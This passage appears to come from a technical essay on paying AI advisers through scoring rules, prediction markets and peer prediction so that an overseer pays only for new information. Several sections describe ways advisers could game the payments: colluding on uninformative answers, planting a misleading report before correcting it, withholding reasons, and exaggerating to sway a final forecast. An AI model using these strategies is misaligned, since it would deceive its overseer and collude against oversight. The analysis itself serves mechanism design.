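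E[log₂ p(F|X,Z) − log₂ p(F|X)]

= H(F|X) − H(F|X,Z)

= I(F;Z|X).

The middle line follows because entropy is defined as the average of minus the logarithm of the correct forecast. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) proves the same result for a forecaster who joins after any history of earlier forecasts. In the software example, the log provides 0.275 bits, so the adviser earns $275 on average at $1,000 a bit. It has to deposit $1,585 to cover its loss if it forecasts a 0.9 chance of a fault and there is none.

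The proof assumes that both sides reason correctly from the same prior beliefs and that the baseline uses everything in X.

Opening with the baseline can also save the adviser from reading the files. In the example, the log multiplies the odds of a fault by 27/7 when it points towards one and by 9/49 when it points away. Suppose that the log and the files are independent given whether there is a fault. If the log points towards a fault, an adviser that has seen only the log can then take the published forecast of 0.7, which is odds of 7 to 3, and multiply by 27/7 to get 9 to 1.

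### Subtracting a score or scoring an update

Two ways of using a baseline look nearly identical. Under *score subtraction*, the overseer keeps its baseline private, asks the adviser for a forecast, and pays the adviser's score minus the baseline's score. Under *update scoring*, the overseer publishes the baseline, reads the adviser's answer, revises its own forecast, and pays the revised forecast's score minus the baseline's score. An adviser that reads the files and reports the log averages 0.275 bits under both methods, but the methods differ in how much they pay for reading the files.

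The table gives the average pay, in bits, over the files as they occur. An adviser that starts from a probability of 0.5 and knows only the log forecasts either 0.794 or 0.155, depending on the log.

| What the adviser does | Paid from 0.5 | Score subtraction | Update scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.119 | 0 |
| Redoes the derivation | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the log | 0.323 | 0.204 | 0.275 |
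| Does both | 0.394 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

Score subtraction lowers every row by 0.119 bits, so it reduces the payment without changing what the adviser gains by doing more. An adviser with no log still earns 0.119 bits more by redoing the derivation, and one with the log earns 0.071 bits more. If the computing costs $50, both will spend the money to reach a conclusion the overseer has already reached. Under update scoring, they gain nothing by redoing the derivation.

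Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, relies on the general principle in one of the proofs: adding a term that doesn't depend on someone's report leaves that person's incentives where they were. The same holds when a developer trains a model by *policy gradient*, a method in which the model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and R its reward. Training moves the model's weights, on average, in the direction E[R ∇log π(a)], where ∇ is the rate of change as the weights vary. Subtracting the baseline's score C changes this direction by

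E[C ∇log π(a)] = E[C] × Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a)

= E[C] × ∇ Σₐ π(a) = E[C] × ∇1 = 0.

C can be moved outside the average because the model's answer affects neither the baseline nor the outcome. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Developers often subtract such a term anyway because it can make training less noisy, but it won't make a model less inclined to redo the overseer's work.

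Update scoring subtracts the same C, which has just as little effect there. The difference is that the revised forecast already takes the overseer's files into account. If an adviser writes "0.7, because of your test results", the overseer stays at 0.7, as it would have if the adviser had said nothing.

Score subtraction does help when advisers can decline a question and receive zero, because an adviser with only the derivation to offer then has no reason to answer. The overseer should pay for the total score, not the average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that forecasters judged on their average relative score should skip any question that would lower it. If paid by average, an adviser averaging 0.3 bits would withhold a log worth 0.275 bits.

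Sempere and Lawsen also found that some comparisons reward copying. If a platform compares a forecaster's score with the average score of the other forecasters, a forecaster who repeats the crowd's average forecast never scores worse than that average and usually scores better. An overseer could make the same mistake with several runs of its baseline. Suppose two runs give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and the correct probability is 0.7. If the overseer subtracts the average of the two runs' scores, an adviser that repeats 0.7 earns 0.036 bits, or $36, per question on average. Subtracting the score of the averaged forecast instead reduces that payment to zero.

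### When the overseer revises badly

Update scoring depends on how well the overseer revises its probability. An overseer might mistake a well-written restatement of its own test results for fresh evidence and count them twice, which would raise its probability from 0.7 to 0.845. The files justify only 0.7, so the adviser would lose 0.095 bits on average. Payment by outcome thus discourages advisers from presenting old material as new, even when the overseer would believe them.

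Basing the price on the outcome also discourages the selective disclosure that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe, in which a seller moves the buyer's estimate from 10% to 40% and hides the fact that would bring it back down to 20%. Full disclosure still earns the seller an average of 0.06 bits, but hiding that fact now loses an average of 0.07 bits, because the buyer is left at 40% when the true probability is 20%.

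The adviser does lose pay when the overseer makes mistakes. If the overseer fails to understand the log and stays at 0.7, the adviser earns nothing for a good fact. Conitzer suggests dividing the work between *information agents*, who know relevant facts but may be poor at estimating probabilities, and *probability agents*, who have no special information but can judge what a fact implies. Someone friendly with a candidate's staff might report that the staff seem motivated, and a retired campaign worker might judge how much that matters. In Conitzer's design, the probability agents settle on a forecast, an information agent reports something in ordinary language, and the probability agents revise their forecast. Each information agent is later paid for the improvement in the forecast that followed its report, while a market scoring rule sets the payments among the probability agents. In the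 software update example, the adviser would be the information agent, and the overseer could hire or train separate forecasters to revise the probability.

Another example of Conitzer's shows how easily a reviser can go wrong. It can be read as describing a scanner that finds half of all faults and never raises a false alarm. If faults are present half the time, an empty report is still evidence, because it lowers the chance of a fault from 1/2 to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. A correct revision is then worth 0.082 bits on average. An overseer that treats an empty report as no information stays at 0.5 and pays nothing, so the adviser has little reason to run the scanner on updates that are probably sound.

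### Several advisers

When an overseer consults several advisers, a later one may repeat what an earlier one has already revealed. Conitzer considers three people who each have information that would justify a forecast of 0.7, but two of them know the same fact. If the overseer scores each person separately, it pays for that fact twice. A market scoring rule avoids this, but it gives all the credit for the shared fact to whoever reports it first.

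How much order matters depends on whether the facts are *substitutes* or *complements*. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less the more one knows of the others, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain depends on how close they are.

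As an example of substitutes, suppose two advisers hold logs from separate machines. Each log is as reliable as the one in the running example, and their errors are independent. The adviser who reports first earns 0.275 bits on average. The second earns only 0.172, because the first report has already moved the forecast most of the way.

Two machines' settings are complements if the update has a fault exactly when they differ (an *exclusive-or*). Each adviser can see one machine, and each setting is on or off with equal probability. Learning one setting leaves the chance of a fault at 0.5, so the adviser who speaks first earns nothing. The second setting then shows whether there is a fault, so the adviser who reveals it earns a full bit.

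Conitzer proposes paying each adviser its Shapley value, which is its marginal contribution averaged over the orders in which the advisers could speak. In the exclusive-or case, each adviser gets half a bit. The overseer's files should come first in every order, so that no adviser gets credit for them. Conitzer also proposes a *pivotal* payment, which gives each adviser the score of the forecast based on everyone's information minus the score of the forecast made without that adviser's information.

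| Case (bits) | Speaks first | Speaks second | Shapley, each | Pivotal, each | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the same log | 0.275 | 0 | 0.137 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Two similar logs | 0.275 | 0.172 | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.447 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley payments always add up to the information received, but pivotal payments can total more or less. They come to 2 bits for the exclusive-or, and to nothing when two advisers both fetch the same log. But pivotal payments keep honesty optimal even when the advisers already know one another's facts. Under Shapley payments, an adviser that has learned of another's log gains by reporting it as its own, which changes the payments from 0.275 and 0 to 0.137 each. This matters if the advisers are AI systems that can pass messages.

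To compute exact Shapley payments for ten advisers, the overseer needs 1,024 forecasts, one for each subset of advisers, even though the advisers can speak in 3,628,800 orders. It can reduce this to ten forecasts by drawing one order at random and paying by that order, which still gives every adviser its Shapley value on average. If advisers can't see one another's reports, a random order seems the best default.

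### Speaking early and waiting

Timing becomes a problem when advisers can choose when to disclose information. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, note that market scoring rules make honest reporting optimal for traders who ignore how their reports affect their own later profits. Traders who consider this effect may earn more by withholding some information.

Kong and Schoenebeck analyse the simplest case, in which Alice may speak, then Bob, then Alice again. By the formula for average pay, Alice earns I(F;A) if she reveals her information A at once and I(F;A|B) if she waits for Bob to reveal B. With the two similar logs, she earns 0.275 bits by speaking first and 0.172 by waiting, so she speaks first. In the exclusive-or case, she earns 0 bits by speaking first and 1 by waiting, so she waits. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that revealing part of A early and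 the rest later doesn't earn her more than the better of these two choices when A and B are independent, or independent once the outcome is fixed.

Chen and Waggoner extend this to any number of traders and any order of trading. If the traders' information consists of substitutes in a strict sense, which also covers partial and deliberately blurred disclosures, everyone reveals it as early as possible in every equilibrium. If it consists of complements, everyone delays as long as possible. The converses also hold. For example, if the information does not consist of substitutes, there is some trading order with no equilibrium in which everyone reveals it as early as possible. Choosing a different scoring rule is not a general remedy, because Chen and Waggoner's results on designing one that turns given pieces of information into substitutes were mostly negative.

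An overseer that runs its own AI advisers can use a simpler remedy and give each adviser a single turn, in an order it chooses. An adviser with no second turn gains nothing by waiting or lying, whereas a second turn can make lying very profitable. Conitzer describes such a case, a slight change to the exclusive-or example. Suppose the second machine's setting is on with probability 0.51, and the first adviser sees that its own machine is off. The honest forecast of a fault is 0.51, and moving there from 0.5 earns 0.0003 bits, or 29 cents. The second adviser can tell from this small move what the first one saw, and so knows the answer. But if the first adviser moves to 0.49 instead, a trusting second adviser infers the opposite and might move the forecast to within 0.01 of certainty in the wrong direction. The first adviser can then correct it on its second turn and collect about 6.6 bits.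 Most of that comes out of the second adviser's deposit, since the overseer still pays only one bit in total.

One turn each isn't enough if advisers report only probabilities. In the original exclusive-or, both would honestly say 0.5, and the overseer would never learn what they jointly know. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2005) studies markets in which each trader holds one bit of the evidence. In its simplified model, the price is certain to reach the right answer, whatever the prior beliefs, if the answer is a weighted threshold of the bits. A weighted threshold gives each bit a weight and checks whether the weights of the bits that are on add up to more than a fixed amount. This covers a majority vote but not an exclusive-or. Advisers should therefore report the facts themselves along with their forecasts, as they do in Conitzer's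 schemes.

The overseer can also use the distinction to decide when to stop asking. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if n advisers hold facts that are independent once the outcome is fixed, and none of them could earn more than ε bits by saying more, then at most nε bits remain undisclosed. For example, if ten advisers could each add at most 0.01 bits, at most 0.1 bits remain undisclosed. This guarantee does not hold for complements. In the exclusive-or case, neither adviser could earn anything by speaking alone, yet one bit remains undisclosed.

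### Covering the cost of finding out

Suppose the adviser must pay $100 to retrieve its log, which so far has been free. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) gives the condition under which the adviser will retrieve it. The adviser's expected payment with the information must exceed its expected payment without it by at least the cost. Under the log score with a published baseline, the difference is b × I(F;Z|X), or 0.275b, so the overseer must offer at least $364 a bit. At $1,000 a bit, the adviser will retrieve any such log that costs less than $275.

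The forum essay *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats the subsidy parameter, b, as a price that should reflect how important the question is. The sponsor may want to lower b once a key fact becomes public.

A human adviser or a small firm may be unwilling to risk owing money. At $364 a bit, an adviser that moves the forecast to 0.9 owes $577 if there is no fault. The overseer could add $577 to every payment so the adviser never owes anything, but it would then pay $677 on average for a $100 log.

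Papireddygari and Waggoner work out the cheapest payment that never charges the adviser. The adviser chooses one of a set of tickets, one for each outcome, with prizes inversely proportional to the baseline probabilities. In this example, one ticket pays $225 if the update has a fault and the other pays $525 if it doesn't. An adviser that hasn't seen the log expects 0.7 × $225 = 0.3 × $525 = $157.50 from either ticket. An adviser that has seen it picks the better ticket and expects 0.9 × $225 = $202.50 when the log points to a fault and 0.7 × $525 = $367.50 when it points to no fault. The average is $257.50, which is $100 more than without the log. To set the prizes, the overseer has to know how informative such logs usually are, which it could estimate from earlier ones.

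So even the cheapest scheme of this kind pays $157.50 to an adviser that contributes nothing. Some such payment is unavoidable, because a ticket that never costs the adviser anything and sometimes pays has a positive expected value for any holder, unless the baseline rules out the outcome it pays on. To pay nothing for a repeated derivation, an overseer must therefore be able to charge advisers who turn out to be wrong. This is easy in training, because a negative reward doesn't have to be collected from anyone. An overseer buying advice from outsiders has to ask for a deposit or accept the extra cost.

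### Keeping the reasons secret

A market scoring rule pays an adviser for improving the forecast, even if the adviser doesn't explain why it changed the number. The adviser can move the forecast to 0.9 without sharing the log that justifies it. The overseer then has a good forecast but can't check it or use the log to find the fault.

Human forecasters do behave this way when they compete for accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen found that five of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, left comments on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast, while another commented on 60%. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, particularly in tournaments with prize money, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share." The organizers of one tournament on AI progress started requiring at least three comments from each participant. Comment rates alone don't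 prove that the incentive discourages sharing, since writing comments also takes time, but the forecaster's explanation fits what we would expect under the payment rule.

Update scoring gives an adviser more reason to explain itself, because a fact that the overseer never hears can't improve the overseer's forecast. But a number alone can also persuade the overseer. Sempere and Lawsen observe that when a forecaster with a good record says 100% without explaining why, others may infer that the forecaster knows something. An overseer could refuse to change its forecast without an explanation, but then it would lose any knowledge the adviser can't put into words.

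An adviser gains most from secrecy when the same fact bears on several questions. Suppose the log is equally informative about a second update that the overseer will ask about next month, and that its effects on the two forecasts are independent. An adviser that keeps the log secret can earn 0.275 bits on each forecast. If it discloses the log now, the log joins the overseer's files, the next baseline includes it, and the adviser earns 0.275 bits only once. The overseer can remove this motive by opening both questions together and paying for the improvement in both forecasts when the adviser discloses the log. Hanson designed the market scoring rule with combinations of questions in mind, and showed that under the log score, the sponsor's maximum cost for covering every combination of a set of questions is no greater than for covering the questions separately. The adviser still has a reason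 to keep the log secret in case it bears on questions that nobody has thought to ask yet.

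## Paying when the outcome is never observed

A market scoring rule needs an observed outcome, and many questions never have one. If the company withdraws the software update, nobody will learn whether it would have failed. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives other examples, such as the effects of a policy or whether a post counts as misinformation. The overseer can still ask several advisers and compare their answers. *Peer prediction* schemes pay each adviser according to how its report relates to the others' reports.

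### Scoring one adviser against another

Paying advisers only for agreeing gives them a reason to hide unusual findings. Suppose 5% of updates have a fault, and two advisers each run a private test that gives the wrong result 10% of the time, with independent errors. A test comes out positive for 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of updates, and both come out positive for 0.05 × 0.9² + 0.95 × 0.1² = 5%. When one adviser's test is positive, the other's is positive with a probability of only 0.05/0.14, or 36%, so an adviser paid for agreeing does better by reporting a negative.

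*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) avoids this by treating each report as a forecast of the other one. The first adviser reports only its test result, and the overseer uses it to work out how likely the second adviser is to report a positive. Once the second report arrives, the overseer scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule and pays the first adviser the score. In the example, a positive report raises the forecast from 14% to 36%, and a negative one lowers it to 10%. If the payment is the forecast's log score minus the log score of the original 14% forecast, an adviser with a positive result expects 0.21 bits if it reports the result and −0.11 bits if it reports a negative instead.

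Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, which means neither adviser gains by lying if the other is honest. The assumptions are demanding. The overseer must know the joint probabilities of the reports, the advisers must believe the same probabilities, and different test results must imply different forecasts.

Besides honest testing, there is another equilibrium in which both advisers report a positive for every update without running any tests. Each then earns log₂(0.36/0.14) = 1.35 bits a question, and an adviser that switched to a negative would lose 0.42 bits. Honest testing earns an average of 0.037 bits, so reporting without testing earns nearly 37 times as much. Human advisers might never find this arrangement, but two AI models seem much more likely to if a developer trains them on the reward for thousands of rounds.

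### Answers that are more common than predicted

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) gives a method that doesn't require the overseer to know the probabilities. Each adviser gives an answer and predicts how the other advisers will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the advisers predicted. An adviser in the minority still has reason to be honest, because the others have probably underestimated how many advisers share that adviser's view.

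Suppose a large group of advisers is asked about an update that is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and each has a test with a 10% error rate. The update is faulty, so 90% of them report a fault. Advisers whose test found a fault predicted that 82% would report one, and the rest predicted 18%. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) analyses the version in which the overseer compares the actual share with the prediction of one randomly chosen adviser. A report of a fault earns log₂(0.9/0.82) = 0.13 bits if the chosen adviser predicted 82%, and log₂(0.9/0.18) = 2.32 bits if that adviser predicted 18%. The 10% who wrongly report no fault lose about one bit each on average, so the average over all advisers is 0.21 bits.

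If W is the true state of the world and Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the private signals of two advisers, this *information score* averages I(W;Yᵢ|Yⱼ). A second score rewards accurate predictions and averages −0.21 bits here, so the overseer must give the information score more weight for the total to be positive. The theorem assumes that the advisers have the same prior beliefs, that their signals are independent and follow the same distribution once W is fixed, and that there are infinitely many advisers.

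The formula already conditions on what another adviser knows. If every adviser makes the same derivation from the overseer's files, each also predicts that the others will report it, so the derivation earns nothing. The overseer wants this result, but it depends on what the advisers have in common, not on what the overseer could work out. Suppose half of them skip a yes-or-no derivation and guess. The correct answer then gets 75% support, while the guessers predicted 50%, so it earns log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.58 bits whenever the overseer compares it with a guesser's prediction. And if all the advisers have seen a crash log that the overseer has not, reporting it earns nothing, even though the overseer would have paid for it.

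### Why a garbled report earns less

Kong and Schoenebeck put these schemes into one framework. The overseer pays each adviser the mutual information between its report and another adviser's report. By the data-processing inequality, an adviser cannot add information about the other report by lying, rounding off its answer or mixing in noise.

The proof takes two lines. Let Y be the adviser's signal, R the report it makes from Y, and Y′ the other adviser's report. The *chain rule* for mutual information splits the information in Y and R together in two ways:

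I(Y,R;Y′) = I(Y;Y′) + I(R;Y′|Y) = I(Y;Y′)

I(Y,R;Y′) = I(R;Y′) + I(Y;Y′|R) ≥ I(R;Y′).

On the first line, I(R;Y′|Y) is zero because the adviser made R from Y without seeing Y′. On the second, I(Y;Y′|R) can't be negative. So I(R;Y′) ≤ I(Y;Y′). This holds whatever the other adviser does, including lying, so the adviser can't do better than to report honestly.

When an update is equally likely to be faulty or sound, two tests of it agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so their mutual information is 1 − H(0.82) = 0.32 bits. If one adviser flips a random tenth of its reports, this falls to 0.20 bits. If both advisers always report a positive, their reports have no mutual information and they earn nothing, whereas the original scheme paid 1.35 bits for this arrangement.

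Two advisers can still lie without being paid less if they both swap their labels. If both report "faulty" for every negative test and "sound" for every positive one, their reports have exactly as much mutual information as honest reports. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no scheme can pay honesty strictly more than every such relabelling if the overseer doesn't know the prior probabilities. They regard relabelling as unnatural and risky, since it takes as much effort as honesty, and a few questions with known answers would expose it.

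### Advisers who make the same derivation

The framework measures what two advisers have in common, which includes the overseer's files. Suppose the files determine whether the update will still open documents from older versions. Call this derived bit D, with yes and no equally likely. Each adviser works out D and also has a private test of whether the update is faulty, with a 10% error rate as before. The update is equally likely to be faulty or not, independently of D. The table shows what the first adviser earns, in bits, if the second reports both D and its test result.

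| The first adviser reports | Plain mutual information | Mutual information given D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The derived bit | 1 | 0 |
| The test result | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Both | 1.32 | 0.32 |

A payment equal to the plain mutual information is 1.32 bits, and 76% of that is for a conclusion the overseer could have reached alone. An adviser with time for only one of the two tasks would do the derivation and skip the test.

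Advisers can also use the files they share to earn payment without deriving anything useful. Suppose the overseer asks only whether the update has a fault. If both advisers answer "yes" whenever the code has an odd number of characters, they always agree and give each answer about half the time. They earn a full bit each, three times what they would earn by reporting their test results honestly. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because it compares a report with everything the adviser knows, which includes the code as well as the adviser's test result.

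The remedy is to condition on the overseer's own summary, S, and pay I(R₁;R₂|S) for the reports R₁ and R₂. As Kong and Schoenebeck show, the log score pays this amount on average if the second report takes the place of the outcome:

1. The overseer writes down everything it can derive within its budget, before it reads any report.
2. It forecasts the second adviser's report from this summary alone.
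3. It reads the first adviser's report and revises the forecast.
4. It reads the second report and pays the first adviser the log score of the revised forecast minus that of the original one.

In the example, an overseer with no summary gives each of the four possible reports a probability of 1/4. After the first report, it gives 0.82 to the same report and 0.18 to the one with the opposite test result, so the average payment is 0.82 × log₂(0.82/0.25) + 0.18 × log₂(0.18/0.25) = 1.32 bits. If the overseer has already worked out D, it starts with a probability of 1/2 for each of the two remaining reports, and the average payment falls to 0.32 bits. The odd-character trick earns nothing, because the overseer can count characters too.

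An unfinished summary leaves a surprising amount to pay for. If the overseer gets D right 95% of the time and knows it, H(0.95) = 0.29 bits of the derivation remain, almost as much as the scheme pays for the test. The scheme also pays in full for a hard derivation that both advisers completed but the overseer could not, so it doesn't distinguish private facts from checkable computation.

Conditioning also can't make up for the missing outcome. In the running example, the adviser's log provided 0.275 bits about the fault. If a second adviser has an equally reliable log with independent errors, the two logs share only 0.103 bits once the files are known. The overseer would have to pay about 2.7 times as much per bit to give the adviser the same incentive to fetch its log. An adviser earns nothing for reporting a fact that no other adviser has evidence about, so the scheme works worst for the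 most exclusive information.

### Experts and cheap signals

An expert faces the same problem when its peers know less. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert whose pay depends on matching the others has good reason to say Florida.

Its main example is a group of students grading an essay. They can check the essay's length, which takes almost no effort, or assess the writing, or judge the quality of the ideas. Good ideas usually come with good writing. If graders are paid by plain mutual information, one who stops at the writing earns almost 99% as much as one who also judges the ideas, so hardly anyone would bother to judge the ideas.

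The proposed remedy asks graders for both their quick impressions and their considered judgement. It assumes that experts know what less careful people will think, which is plausible for a grader who noticed the neat prose before finding the weak argument. The overseer then pays for each level of information given what peers reported at the levels below, and sets a separate price for each level. Under this remedy, for judgements of quality, a grader who looked only at the writing earns 36% as much as one who went further.

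The remaining 36% comes from noise. Graders in the example misjudge the writing 10% of the time, so one grader's impression doesn't fully account for another's. Everyone measures length exactly, so it leaves no remainder. An overseer that carries out a derivation itself and gets a definite answer can therefore exclude it from payment more completely than one that relies on other advisers' rough versions of it.

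Prices can make up for some of this. In the example, two of the ten graders can judge quality at an effort cost of 5 and writing at a cost of 2. Under the lowest prices that get them to judge quality, a unit of information about quality earns about 760 times as much as a unit about writing. A grader who judges quality then earns 5, while one who judges only the writing earns 1.86, slightly less than the effort cost of 2. At least two graders must find the extra effort worthwhile, because a lone expert would have no other quality judgment to match.

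### Copies of the same model

Every scheme so far treats agreement as evidence of a common fact. But advisers that are copies of one AI model may agree because they make the same mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem for AI systems doing safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Shared weights, data and training may make the systems' outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. Someone who misjudges this correlation when combining the results can reach a badly mistaken conclusion, even if each result is sound on its own.

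This distorts payment in the test example. Suppose that, because the two advisers are copies, they give the same answer on some questions, right or wrong, while their errors on the others are independent. Each still has an error rate of 10%.

| How often the copies share a result | Pay for each adviser (bits) | What both reports together reveal about the fault (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.32 | 0.74 |
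| Half the time | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.53 |

As the copies become more alike, the overseer pays more for less information. It may also become overconfident. Two independent positive tests justify a probability of 0.81/0.82, or about 99%, that the update has a fault, but positive results from two identical copies justify only 90%.

Conditioning on the overseer's summary doesn't solve this, because the overseer can't derive a mistake that comes from another model's weights. Two copies of a model could invent the same detail about an update and be paid as if both had found a private fact. The overseer can reduce the problem by running another copy of the advisers' model on the overseer's files, without any private material, and adding that copy's answer to the summary. The advisers then earn nothing for inventions that the weights reliably produce from those files. This also removes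 the reward for true facts stored in the weights, and it can't catch two copies that misread the same private log in the same way. Advisers from different developers, with different sources, would be safer, though they may have trained on much of the same text.

### How many questions the overseer needs

Kong and Schoenebeck call the mutual-information payment "wishful thinking" as it stands, because it depends on probabilities that the overseer doesn't know. The overseer can estimate them by asking many similar questions in random order and counting how often each pair of answers occurs. Their honesty guarantee for this method assumes infinitely many questions.

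With a fixed number of questions, no payment rule can make the average payment exactly equal the Shannon mutual information. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) ask which other measures could replace it. They require that independent reports earn zero on average and that neither adviser can raise the average payment by garbling their reports. With three or fewer questions, only a payment that always averages zero meets both requirements. With four or five yes-or-no questions, exactly one measure works, apart from changes of scale, and with six or more there are others.

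The measure that works is *determinant mutual information*. Write p(yes,no) for the probability that the first adviser answers yes and the second no, and likewise for the other pairs. The measure is

[p(yes,yes) × p(no,no) − p(yes,no) × p(no,yes)]².

Two honest tests with 10% errors give (0.41² − 0.09²)² = 0.16² = 0.0256. Four questions, split into two pairs, are enough to estimate this square. The order within each pair must be fixed in advance. A pair scores 1 if both advisers answer yes to the first question and no to the second, −1 if the first adviser answers yes then no while the second answers no then yes, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the expression in brackets, so multiplying the two pairs' scores gives the square on average. Garbling a report multiplies that expression by a number between −1 and 1, so it can't raise the square.

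The new measure doesn't fix the problem of common files. Advisers that answer according to whether the code has an odd number of characters earn 0.25² = 0.0625, more than twice the honest amount. To condition on its summary, the overseer has to compare questions with the same summary, much as *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* suggests comparing essays without typos. Each group needs at least four questions. A summary with ten yes-or-no findings has 1,024 possible versions, so covering all of them would take at least 4,096 questions. Written answers almost never repeat exactly, so an overseer would have to use a language model to estimate how much they overlap.

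Allowing more possible answers also requires more questions. Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that if both advisers choose among n answers, a scheme with these guarantees needs 2n questions, so a ten-point scale needs twenty. If one adviser gives a rating from one to five and the other answers only yes or no, the first must earn zero on average under any such scheme. An overseer who wants detailed answers from one adviser therefore needs a second adviser who answers in equal detail.

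Asking a variable number of questions avoids some of these limits. Aznag and colleagues describe a measure based on the quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score, that needs fewer than three questions on average, however many answers are possible. It penalizes every garbling that changes what a report implies about the other adviser's answer, which determinant mutual information doesn't always do when there are more than two possible answers.

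### Markets that settle on their last forecast

The schemes above compare separate reports, whereas a market scoring rule builds one forecast in steps. Srinivasan and colleagues adapt the market to questions without outcomes by letting its final forecast stand in for the truth. If an adviser moves the forecast from q₀ to q₁ and the market ends at r, it receives

r log₂(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

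An overseer could open such a market with its own baseline, so that an adviser who restates the overseer's files still earns nothing. If everyone is honest, an adviser expects the final forecast to equal its own belief on average, so it expects the same pay as if the outcome settled the market. The adviser with the log would again earn 0.275 bits on average.

An adviser can influence the forecast that determines its pay. Suppose the adviser's belief rises from 0.7 to 0.9 after it reads the log, and a final forecaster with no information of its own repeats whatever the adviser reports. An honest report earns 0.168 bits, but a report of 0.99 earns 0.446. To prevent this, enough well-informed advisers must report afterwards to outweigh the exaggeration. If each one's signal is wrong 10% of the time, the bound that Srinivasan and colleagues prove requires 11 further advisers to guarantee that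 nobody can expect to shift the final forecast more than one percentage point from their own honest belief.

The last few advisers have nobody after them to correct an exaggeration, so the market can end at random after any report, and the last k advisers receive a flat fee. If the overseer wants about 100 scored advisers and 11 on a flat fee, it can end the market with probability 1/111 after each report. Each adviser then has about a 90% chance that its forecast will affect its pay. An overseer with trusted advisers could place them at the end instead.

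Honest reporting is an equilibrium under assumptions close to those of an ordinary prediction market. Advisers must be rational, share the same prior beliefs, and have signals that are independent given the truth. Uninformative equilibria also exist, but advisers earn nothing in them. Independence is the hardest assumption to meet with AI advisers, because eleven copies of a model that share the same errors may correct an exaggeration no better than one copy would.

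Experiments have not yet settled whether people or AI systems would behave as the theory predicts, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for such tests. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the design as closer to sequential peer prediction than to a market. It also discusses a conventional market on whether scientific results would replicate, which organizers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders had expected their pay to depend on real outcomes. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that people forecast well when they know their pay will depend only on other forecasts.

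### Rerunning one adviser

An AI adviser can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, so it may be possible to do without peers. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) uses repeated runs of one AI worker to measure how much its answer depends on the task. A *critic*, which may be another AI system, decides which answers count as the same.

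1. Draw a task at random and record the worker's answer.
2. Run the worker on the same task again until it gives a matching answer. Call the number of runs s.
3. Run the worker on freshly drawn tasks until it gives a matching answer. Call the number of runs t.
4. Pay (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(s − 1)), where a sum with no terms is zero.

If the answer is specific to its task, a match comes quickly on the same task and slowly on others, so the payment is high. If each run matches with probability p, the wait exceeds j runs with probability (1 − p)ʲ, so the average of the sum is (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … = −ln p. Over many tasks, the payment therefore averages exactly the mutual information between the task X and the type of answer A, measured with natural logarithms. Garbling the answers can't raise this average, so honest answers and a suitable critic form an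 equilibrium.

Comparing runs with one another would give a lower number. Suppose the task is a single fair bit, which the worker reports with a 10% error rate. Each answer contains 0.53 bits about the task, but two answers share only 0.32 bits, because both contain errors. Robertson's method recovers the full 0.53 bits. In this example it needs five runs on average, including the first, though an unlucky sequence can take far more. The method also requires a worker that behaves the same way on every run and does not adapt to earlier runs.

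The score I(X;A) measures information about the task, and this information is zero for an overseer who already has the task. A worker that copied the task bit back without error would score a full bit, the maximum, and tell the overseer nothing. In one of Robertson's examples, the worker returns the task bit along with an unrelated random bit, and a critic that ignores the second bit loses nothing. If that second bit were a private fact unrelated to the task, it would also add nothing to the score.

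Some private facts would raise the score, but not because they are private. Suppose the adviser can look up a private log for each update. Its report of the log would stay the same when the overseer reruns an update and would often differ between updates, so it would score well. A checksum of the code would score well for the same reason, so the overseer can't tell from the score whether an answer contains anything new. The method is better suited to checking whether a summary retains a document's content, or whether an adviser gives every question the same stock reply.

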